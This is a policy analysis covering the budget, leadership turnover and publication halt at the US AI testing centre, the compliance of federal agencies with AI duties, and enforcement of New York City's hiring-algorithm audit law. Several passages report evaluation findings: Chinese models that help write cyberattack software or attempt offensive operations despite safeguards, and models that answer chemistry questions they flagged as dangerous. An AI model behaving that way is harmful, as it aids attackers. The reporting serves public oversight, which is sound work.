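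The framework may also be less voluntary than it looks. Around the same time, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Companies that saw this had good reason to agree to the framework in August, so their agreement is weak evidence that they will cooperate once the pressure eases. Short and Toffel found the same with factories that promised to regulate themselves under threat. In early August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026).

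### Money and staff

Published figures for the centre's annual budget differ. An Associated Press report from November 2026, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gives $10 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, gives about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September.

The difference comes from a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and IFP counts half of the loan in each year, which brings 2026 to $15 million. The loan was due to run out at the end of that fiscal year, so unless something replaced it, the centre had a third less to spend by the time the Associated Press published its figure.

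Either sum is small for the work involved. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre a long list of tasks, and IFP estimated the staff and equipment each would need:

| Work | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitor AI progress and run tests | $13.7 million |
| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
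| Management, support staff, computing power, contracts and other costs | About $32 million |
| Total | Up to $84 million |

A reduced version that ran basic tests and dropped many secondary tasks would cost $26 million. These estimates come from an organisation that wants the centre to have more money, and they assume the same salary for everyone from administrators to senior researchers. But the difference between $10 million and the estimates is too large for these factors to explain. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing power.

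The Action Plan therefore looks like an unfunded mandate, although its recommendations about what agencies "should" do are not binding. The White House did later ask Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, which would cover the reduced version.

Reliable staff numbers are scarce. NIST describes the centre's teams as "small", and the Associated Press reports departures but doesn't give a number. The centre has kept some highly regarded specialists, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models and was the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026.

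### Three heads in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer reported that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

Chris Fall replaced him in late April. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, so he was an experienced manager and politically acceptable. He resigned in July, after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the resignation, and the Commerce Department confirmed it. Representative Ro Khanna later wrote that, according to public reporting, the White House had forced Fall out too.

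The department said that Arvind Raman, NIST's director, would also serve as the centre's acting director (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). The vacancy came while the administration was reconsidering how to oversee frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In early November Raman was still doing both jobs.

### The halt to published evaluations

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo, summarising the *Journal*'s article, says the instruction came amid fears that people could use models such as Mythos to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

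The pause wasn't complete at first. On 17 July the centre published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The centre found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model of its kind at release, that it would help develop software for cyberattacks, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. Later that month the centre and the UK's institute released a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. By November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

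Some of its work still reaches the public through partners. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre to test whether models help with work that could be useful or dangerous. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67 percent correctly, and that models usually answered even the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. Scale and the centre had announced their agreement in February 2025, 20 months before this first test appeared.

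Members of both parties objected to the halt. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), he supported a larger role for the NSA but argued that published findings help researchers and that the centre's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department why the White House had removed the centre's leaders, why the department had taken down the page about its agreements, and why officials had blocked reports. He was especially concerned that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda. The Action Plan had specifically asked for such tests, but none of the main findings on GLM-5.2 concerned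 propaganda or censorship.

Fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold details of how a model breaks into computers, but it does not explain why the centre would withhold findings on propaganda, which would not help a hacker. The July report on GLM-5.2 also shows that the centre could publish conclusions about a model's cyber abilities without including instructions for an attack.

### Closer to the White House

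On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs science and technology policy there, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

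According to the same report, Lutnick had already invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's dismissal. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that political staff could now soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry, which the administration has largely trusted to police itself. In September, for example, the administration announced an agreement with six developers without saying how it would monitor them. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders could not tell if someone had.

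Other people expect the move to give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June support this view. The centre appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government forced the model offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Yet Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the centre's tests seem to have had little effect. Officials who work alongside those advisers might at least be listened to.

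The centre had little formal independence to lose. No statute protects its director or its right to publish, and the White House could remove Burns without anyone else's approval. But the centre did have some distance from the president's staff and a habit of publishing. The hopeful reading will look right if the centre resumes publishing and gets a permanent director and more money. None of these had happened by early November, although the new arrangement was then only weeks old.

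### Comparison with the UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work and also has no power to regulate. The Associated Press says the American centre has about an eighth of the institute's budget, while Transformer says the institute has almost six times the centre's funding. Taking the centre's budget as $10 million for the first ratio and $15 million for the second gives the institute $80 million and $90 million, so its budget is probably between the two. Even with more than three times as many staff, the institute has more money per person for computing power and outside help.

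The UK institute's work is easier to see than CAISI's. The safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This suggests that the British testers had good access to American models and used it well. The American testers may also have found vulnerabilities, since they can work in classified settings and the developers choose what to publish.

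The UK institute has had trouble with access too. Leading developers agreed at a summit in Britain to let governments test new models before release, but *Politico* reported in April 2024, nearly six months later, that most of them had not yet given the institute such access. Its access still depends on the developers' consent. Open-weight models pose a further problem for both governments, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. GLM-5.2 had been out for 22 days when CAISI finished testing it, and CAISI published the results nine days later. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, but its developer, Moonshot AI, released the model the same month.

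Money probably explains much of the difference in how many tests the two bodies can run and how thoroughly they run them, but less of the difference in their influence. The UK institute's staff know whom to tell when they find something serious. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre.

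The UK institute is close to the head of government and developers still publish its findings, which complicates the criticism of CAISI's move closer to the White House. Such closeness does not have to prevent publication. But CAISI has a worse starting point, because officials had told it to stop publishing before it moved.

### Capacity and political will

If the centre had received $84 million in 2025, it could have hired more specialists, tested more models and developed chemistry tests faster. It might also have appeared more often in developers' safety documents. These shortfalls come mainly from a lack of capacity, and they began before the disputes of 2026.

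The administration decided that Burns would leave, that the centre would not be in charge of the new framework, and that publication would stop. More money would not have changed these decisions, including the one on publication, since a centre that has finished an evaluation can publish a summary at little extra cost. A long delegation chain doesn't explain them either, because the White House could act quickly and with few approvals.

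The administration asked Congress for more money and signed three new testing agreements, but it also restricted what the centre could publish and removed a director it had just appointed. It seems to want the government to test frontier models while keeping the results and the decisions close to the president. Parts of that may be reasonable, since the NSA knows more about cyberattacks than NIST does, and models had become much better at carrying them out by the spring of 2026. Implementation research is of limited use for judging such a deliberate change.

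The centre's budget depends partly on NIST's leaders, not only on Congress. IFP notes that NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and that leaders can move roughly 70 percent of it between purposes. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to $26 million would take $11 million, or about 1.4 percent of that movable money. NIST's other laboratories would lose the $11 million, and some of them may need it just as much.

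### Bills to put the centre into law

The House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for a bill that would give the centre a basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment proposing $100 million, but then withdrew it. He said it was not yet possible to know how much the centre needed.

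A House rule was also an obstacle because, as Transformer explains, it stops a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. That is less than the president had requested and less than the reduced version of the centre would cost. An authorisation also provides no money by itself, and Congress has to appropriate the funds separately.

A broader draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and have the centre license independent auditors for AI models. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws, which lost it the support of most Democrats. Its sponsors had not introduced it by July.

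The committee's vote did not change what the centre could spend or do, and in November its allocation was still $10 million a year. If the committee's bill became law, it would be harder for a president to abolish the centre or quietly take away its tasks, but developers and officials could still ignore its findings.

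## AI duties placed on US federal agencies

The US government's centre for testing AI models has a small budget for its long list of tasks. Other federal agencies have taken on dozens of AI duties since 2019, many of them unfunded. Presidents imposed most of these duties by executive order, and an order cannot appropriate money, so agencies had to staff and fund the work from their existing budgets. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, and researchers at Stanford University have both checked what the agencies did.

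### Two orders and an act

Executive Order 13859, which President Trump signed in February 2019, covered AI research, data, technical standards, training and regulation. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, had about six months to advise agencies on regulating AI. Agencies with regulatory powers then had another six months to publish plans. Each plan had to list the agency's legal powers over AI, the information it collected from companies, the regulatory barriers to AI and any rules it was considering.

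Executive Order 13960, signed in December 2020, set out nine principles for the government's own use of AI, including reliability and accountability. It required most civilian agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. An agency that found a use inconsistent with the principles had to plan how to correct it.

The AI in Government Act became law the same month. It gave OMB until October 2021 to write guidance on buying AI and preventing discrimination, and gave agencies six more months to publish plans for following it. The government's personnel office had to create a job category for AI specialists and estimate how many each agency needed. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for other agencies, had to set up a centre to help them adopt AI.

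### What researchers could verify

In late 2022, Lawrence, Cui and Ho read the three texts line by line and listed 45 duties, leaving out one whose deadline had not yet passed (*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, 2023). They then searched public records for evidence that officials had carried out each duty, and counted it as done even if officials finished it late.

| Grouped by | Duties | Total | Verified | Unknown | Not done |
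|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Order 13859 | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Source | Order 13960 | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Source | AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Kind | With a deadline | 26 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| Kind | Specific result, no deadline | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Kind | Continuing | 15 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| | All | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

The study's abstract gives the verified share of duties as "fewer than 40 percent". One passage gives the number verified as 11, but the detailed tables add up to 12, or 27 percent.

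Agencies may have carried out some or all of the 26 duties whose status is unknown, since many of these duties didn't require them to publish anything. For example, Executive Order 13960 expected agencies to take part in interagency bodies on trustworthy AI, and officials can attend such meetings without leaving a public record. The number of duties carried out could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 38.

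Deadlines made failures easier to identify, since all seven duties marked as not done had one. They did not clearly make agencies more likely to carry out their duties. Lawrence and colleagues could verify completion of 7 of the 26 duties with deadlines and 5 of the 19 without, about a quarter in both cases. Under the two executive orders alone, completion was verified somewhat more often for duties with deadlines, but officials missed all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act.

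### Plans and inventories

OMB published its advice on regulating AI in November 2020, more than a year late, and agencies' plans were due the following May. Nobody had published a list of the agencies that had to write one, so Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the responsible White House committee. They got no answer and drew up their own list of 41. Only five of these agencies had published a plan by November 2022, including the Department of Energy, which wrote "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services, also among the five, identified 11 statutes that gave it powers over AI and 10 barriers to using AI.

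The instructions for the inventories were less clear than they seemed, although the inventories look like an administrative task in Matland's terms. The instructions did not specify whether a department should report for its sub-agencies, or whether an agency without AI had to say so. The order also exempted AI "embedded within common commercial products", and agencies had to work out for themselves what that covered.

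Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies that the order may have covered, 168 had not published an inventory of their AI uses, though some of them probably had no AI to report. The 49 that an earlier survey had found using AI are a fairer test, and 23 of them (47 percent) had not published their uses. Published inventories also had gaps. Customs and Border Protection left out the facial recognition system it uses on travellers, although it had built a public website about the system.

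### Staff, leadership or attention

Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of technical expertise, staff and committed leaders, and said vague instructions made the problem worse. Government had trouble hiring specialists. In 2020, less than 2 percent of new PhDs in machine learning went into government, while 60 percent went into industry. Lawrence and colleagues warned that agencies might see the duties as "unfunded mandates" and treat them as checklists. They wanted Congress to provide more money, senior officials to take charge, and future orders to specify which agencies and uses they covered.

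This diagnosis is partly an inference, because the study did not compare agencies' AI staff or budgets with their results. Lawrence and colleagues accept that other causes are possible. Trump signed the second order in the last weeks of his first term, so agencies may have doubted that it would last. Agencies may also neglect tasks far from their main work and report more when doing so helps them. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration listed 36 of the Commerce Department's 49 AI uses, which may have strengthened its case for AI funding.

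Later events also suggest that money was not the only obstacle. At least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation within months of an early version of the study appearing in December 2022, probably too soon for new budgets or staff to be the reason. All but one of the late publishers the researchers knew of were agencies whose finances OMB oversees closely. Publicity and pressure from the White House are more likely explanations. Lack of staff probably does more to explain why inventories were poor than why they were missing, since a good inventory requires people who can recognise AI throughout an agency.

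### What auditors found

GAO could interview officials and ask for documents that agencies had not published. Its *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) covered 23 large civilian agencies. Ten had met all the AI duties specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Twenty agencies had inventories, which listed about 1,200 current and planned AI uses in total, and the other three reported no uses. This was a better publication record than the Stanford researchers had found, but GAO looked later and only at large agencies. But only five of the 20 inventories were complete, and two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

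Some of the most damaging delays were in the offices responsible for instructing agencies. OMB had not issued the guidance that the AI in Government Act required by October 2021, so agencies could not write plans for following it. The White House science office had not told agencies which of them had to write plans on regulation. By May 2024, GAO judged that OMB had met most of its duty, but OMB still had not given agencies the required template for their plans.

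By July 2025, agencies had carried out four of the 35 recommendations that GAO had made to 19 agencies, according to GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). One of the four called for OMB to publish a timetable for its AI guidance, and GAO marked it as done because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained a timetable. The departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and the Interior had all told GAO they would complete some of their recommendations by January 2025, but GAO counted none of these as complete six months later. The change of president in January may have disrupted this work, but most of the recommendations concerned inventories and plans under laws and orders that both administrations had kept.

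### Duties that officials met

Biden's order contained more than 100 requirements. GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) examined 13 that were due by the end of March 2024 and found that officials had fully carried out all of them by June. GAO chose requirements with clear deliverables and dates, so its finding doesn't show how much of the whole order was carried out.

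The 13 requirements were also relatively easy to meet. White House offices or central agencies were responsible for all of them and needed little help from the rest of the government. For example, officials had to set up a council and a task force, issue guidance and review hiring rules. Two required officials only to "consider" something.

Earlier successes had similar advantages. The Commerce Department produced its plan for AI technical standards in August 2019, about six months after Trump's first AI order. It did so through NIST, which already worked on standards. The General Services Administration set up its AI centre, a task within its own control. Agencies reported their spending on AI research through an annual supplement to the president's budget.

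A small central office can write a document by a fixed date, and an auditor can easily check that it exists. Changing how agencies use AI requires staff in hundreds of offices to identify their systems, test them, monitor them and sometimes stop using them, and outsiders may never learn whether they did. The personnel office's work followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. By May 2024 it had estimated how many AI jobs the government had and forecast future numbers, but had not created or updated the job category that agencies could use for hiring.

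### The memos of 2024 and 2025

In March 2024, OMB tried to change practice more directly with a memo on AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Gaikwad and colleagues report that the memo added requirements for notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal. For example, someone whose benefits depended partly on an algorithm should have been able to find that out and ask a person to reconsider the decision.

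The Trump administration replaced the memo about a year later, in April 2025. The new memo uses a single category, "high-impact" AI, for systems that strongly influence decisions on matters such as benefits, medical care, housing and policing. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) explains that agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its costs and its likely effects on civil rights, consult the people affected and monitor it afterwards. The new memo keeps human oversight and appeals but drops the duties to notify people and let them opt out. People who don't know that an agency used AI will find it hard to challenge the AI's part in a decision.

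A new administration deliberately dropped those two duties, so implementation research does little to explain the change. The frequent changes may still have made implementation harder, because an agency that expects new rules within a year has reason to wait. In July 2025 GAO counted 94 current government-wide AI requirements from 14 laws, orders and memos. Officials at OMB and the White House science office declined to meet the auditors for that review, although the science office commented in writing.

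The 2025 rules again required agencies to produce documents by set dates. Agencies had to publish an AI strategy by 30 September 2025. They also had until 29 December to bring their policies into line with a companion memo on buying AI, according to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). Each agency must also have a chief AI officer, so a named person answers for the work. This addresses part of the leadership problem Lawrence and colleagues identified, although an officer without staff or money can do little.

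Audits from 2026 found gaps in both OMB's guidance and agencies' practices. As of January, GAO judged that the guidance fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified. In April, GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) recommended that agencies systematically record what they learn from buying AI. Agencies could then share these lessons through a General Services Administration repository to help others avoid repeating costly mistakes.

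Meanwhile, the inventories have grown quickly. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that AI uses listed by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Digital Government Hub (2026), summarising Brookings Institution research, reports more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, about five times as many as in 2023. Some of the growth may come from fuller reporting, but publishing an inventory has clearly become more routine than in 2022. The totals do not show how many of the riskier systems agencies tested before using them, and each new system adds to the workload of the staff who must do the testing.

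### Grants without safeguards

Neither memo covers grants. A federal agency that buys a high-impact AI system for its own use must test it, but the same agency can give a city or a charity money for a similar system without requiring any test. Advocacy groups had asked OMB to include grants in the 2024 memo, but OMB declined.

Bateyko and Levy collected 40,514 notices of grant opportunities that civilian agencies published from 2009 to 2024. They searched for terms such as "machine learning", read the 633 notices that contained one, and discarded those that mentioned AI only in passing. That left 407 notices that funded AI or encouraged applicants to use it. Nine of them, or 2 percent, set explicit safeguards. For instance, a Library of Congress programme barred recipients from producing teaching materials with generative AI, and a 2018 programme on human trafficking required its recipients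 to hand over AI prototypes for outside auditing.

No government-wide rule required safeguards, so the nine are not evidence that the other agencies broke one. Many of the 407 notices were for research or training, which may not need special conditions. But 25 concerned areas similar to those on OMB's high-impact list, such as predicting whether people on parole would reoffend. The sample leaves out major research funders, including the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, which probably publish their notices elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes* reports that few of the 26 grantmaking agencies have set AI rules for all their grants.

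Agencies can act on their own, but they usually have to act before they award a grant. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) paid for security cameras to reduce crime in public housing, and some local officials used them with facial recognition to track tenants and find grounds for eviction. When members of Congress objected, HUD replied that the officials had broken no rules. It then banned automated surveillance in future grants.

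## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Most federal AI duties in the United States apply only to federal agencies. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in November 2021, applies to private employers that use software to score or sort job applicants, and employers that violate it can be fined. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, called that enforcement "ineffective".

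### What employers must do

Under the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer that wants to screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" must:

- have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it
- publish a summary of the results on its website
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess

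The same duties apply to promotions and to employment agencies. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

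impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 percent). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. Auditors must calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Asian women. Under the four-fifths rule, American discrimination law traditionally treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it could still face a claim under other laws.

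When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Holistic AI, an auditing firm, warned in a comment posted on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that some score distributions could make this measure misleading. Suppose half of 100 men score 90 and the rest score 10, while half of 100 women score 60 and the rest score 40. The median is 50, half of each group scores above it, and the impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But an employer that interviews the top 50 scorers will interview only men.

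Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, because small numbers make ratios unreliable. In the audits the Cornell team collected, this exception removed a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups.

### How the definition narrowed

The bill the council first considered, in 2020, put the main duty on sellers. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* explains that a developer would have had to show a recent bias audit before selling a tool in the city, and offer buyers a new audit every year at no extra cost. The civil liberties group NYCLU (2020) testified that the bill would not meaningfully protect applicants and would "give cover to vendors", a common complaint about symbolic policy.

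By the time the bill came to a vote on 10 November 2021, responsibility for the audit had moved to employers, although the New York City Council's (2021) announcement that day still described a ban on selling unaudited tools. The bill passed by 38 votes to 4, according to the trade association CDIA, and became law without the mayor's signature. The council may have made the change because a city can regulate local employers more easily than software companies elsewhere. But the change probably left DCWP with many more firms to monitor, and it made employers responsible for tools whose code and training data they usually can't examine.

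The law covers a tool only if employers use it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DCWP had to interpret that phrase, and it published its first interpretation in its *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022).

| Text | Who must arrange the audit | When the text covers a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Bill, 2020 | Sellers | It filters candidates automatically by statistical methods |
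| Law, November 2021 | Employers | Its output substantially assists or replaces human judgement |
| First draft rule, September 2022 | Employers | Its output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules or modifies a conclusion based on other factors |
| Final rule, April 2023 | Employers | The same, but without "or modifies" |

Suppose an employer weights a tool's score at 40 percent, and an interview and a work sample at 30 percent each. The law covers that tool. If the employer instead weights all three equally, the score no longer counts for more than the others and the employer needs no audit, even though the score may still determine who gets the job. Removing "or modifies" also narrowed the rule. If a recruiter marks a candidate up slightly after seeing the score, without reversing an earlier conclusion, the first draft would have covered the tool, but the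 final rule probably does not. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) soon pointed out that employers could apparently use a tool outside the listed cases without an audit.

DCWP widened the rule in one respect. The first draft covered only software that its developers had refined in certain technical ways, and the law firm Proskauer notes that the final rule dropped this condition. The narrowing therefore concerned how employers use a tool, which outsiders can't see, rather than the type of software.

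The law was supposed to apply from 1 January 2023, but DCWP did not publish its first draft rule until September 2022. It then postponed enforcement to April because of the number of comments, according to 4A's' *NYC delays enforcement of its law*, and later to 5 July. Software vendors, auditors and employers all submitted comments. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year, objected that waiting ten business days would prolong staff shortages. The six-month delay was modest for an agency that had to define a new kind of audit, and New York had named its enforcer in advance, unlike many EU countries under the AI Act.

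### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices as a job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers had drawn the 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

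The team confirmed that 18 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

These figures do not mean that 95 percent of employers broke the law. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, because they don't know whether the law applies. An employer without a published audit may:

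- use no hiring algorithm
- use one but have decided that its use falls outside the definition
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and be hiding it

Some employers may also have emailed their notices to applicants, which the students could not see because they did not actually apply.

If 20 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, the 18 published audits could mean that 90 percent of them met the publication duty, but if 200 did, the figure would be 9 percent. Both figures assume that the law required every employer with an audit to have one, yet one employer published its audit with a disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool.

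Consumer Reports emailed the employers to check for documents that the students had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The law evidently changed that employer's behaviour, but whether applicants benefited depends on whether its human recruiters are fairer than the tools. Employers don't have to publish impact ratios for their recruiters, so applicants can't make that comparison.

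The published results looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, however, people in the auditing industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

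An employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it, since publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. The researchers put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and argued that a lawsuit could cost much more. The first federal settlement over discriminatory hiring software, in 2023, was for $365,000, which is less than the maximum fine for a year. But the fine deters an employer only if it expects DCWP to notice the violation.

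### Misrouted calls and missed problems

The Comptroller's staff examined how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the staff found that very few people had complained and that DCWP had not tried to find out why. Timko and Schmidt's firm offers bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but a law firm's account of the main findings agrees with theirs.

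The auditors made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. Staff often directed callers to other agencies, and told one to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Hotline staff in effect decided who could use the law, much like Lipsky's street-level officials. They also did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools, so DCWP could not have learned from its records how many people had tried to complain.

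DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified as having published audits, and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of those who carried them out, the audits' data and methods, and how the companies published them. DCWP's staff had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

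One company could account for several of the 17 potential violations, so they do not show that more than half of the companies broke the law. The review also covered only companies that had published something, so it does not show how many others should have published an audit but did not.

The Cornell team's *Null Compliance* holds that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, while the state auditors concluded that the agency could look for violations without a complaint. The auditors have the stronger case. The law grants no special inspection powers, but it lets the city's lawyers go to court over a violation and does not require anyone to complain first. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). At the very least, DCWP could have checked employers' websites for audits more than a year old.

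### The agency's reply and the new commissioner

DCWP accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give clearer instructions for complaints, train staff to handle them, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations on its own, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified.

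The agency blamed limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second argument is weak because an agency that seldom looks for violations and doesn't receive most complaints will have little evidence either way.

The agency's leadership changed soon afterwards. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reports that Sam Levine became commissioner after Zohran Mamdani's election as mayor. Levine had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. According to WilmerHale, the agency now has more money and staff, and a new Research and Analytics Division to support complex investigations. Algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities, but so are pricing, subscriptions and worker protection, which will compete for the same investigators.

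Enforcement of Local Law 144 itself shows less sign of change. By August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page explained that people could report an employer for failing to arrange an audit, although those instructions may be older than the Comptroller's report. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) ordered a study of how hiring algorithms and similar tools affect employees. No penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by November.

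Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited them from using it to discriminate (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). New York City's law, by contrast, requires employers to measure one sign of discrimination but leaves the prohibition to other laws and agencies.

### Wording, complaints and staff

The law's wording lets employers decide whether they have any duties. Even a well-staffed agency would need internal records to tell whether an employer gave a score more weight than an interview, because the employer's website wouldn't show it. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and collecting all audits in one public register. The broader coverage would make some employers pay to audit tools that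 barely affect their decisions, but employers could no longer avoid an audit by relying less on a tool.

Relying on complaints to enforce the law would be a weakness even if the definition were clear. When the bill passed, O'Brien (2021) noted in *A new bill would limit employers’ use of A.I. hiring tools* that candidates rarely know when hidden AI tools are rejecting their applications. To address this, the law requires employers to give notice, but applicants who receive no notice lack the information they would need to complain. Complaints work better for problems like unpaid wages, where the victim can see the harm.

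Pressman and Wildavsky's multiplication shows how few complaints might reach DCWP. Suppose one affected applicant in ten learns that an employer used a tool, one in ten of those discovers that the audit is missing, and one in ten of those calls the hotline. If a quarter of the calls reach DCWP, as in the auditors' test, the agency will hear from one affected applicant in 4,000. The first three figures are invented, but they illustrate how DCWP could receive few complaints even when there are many violations.

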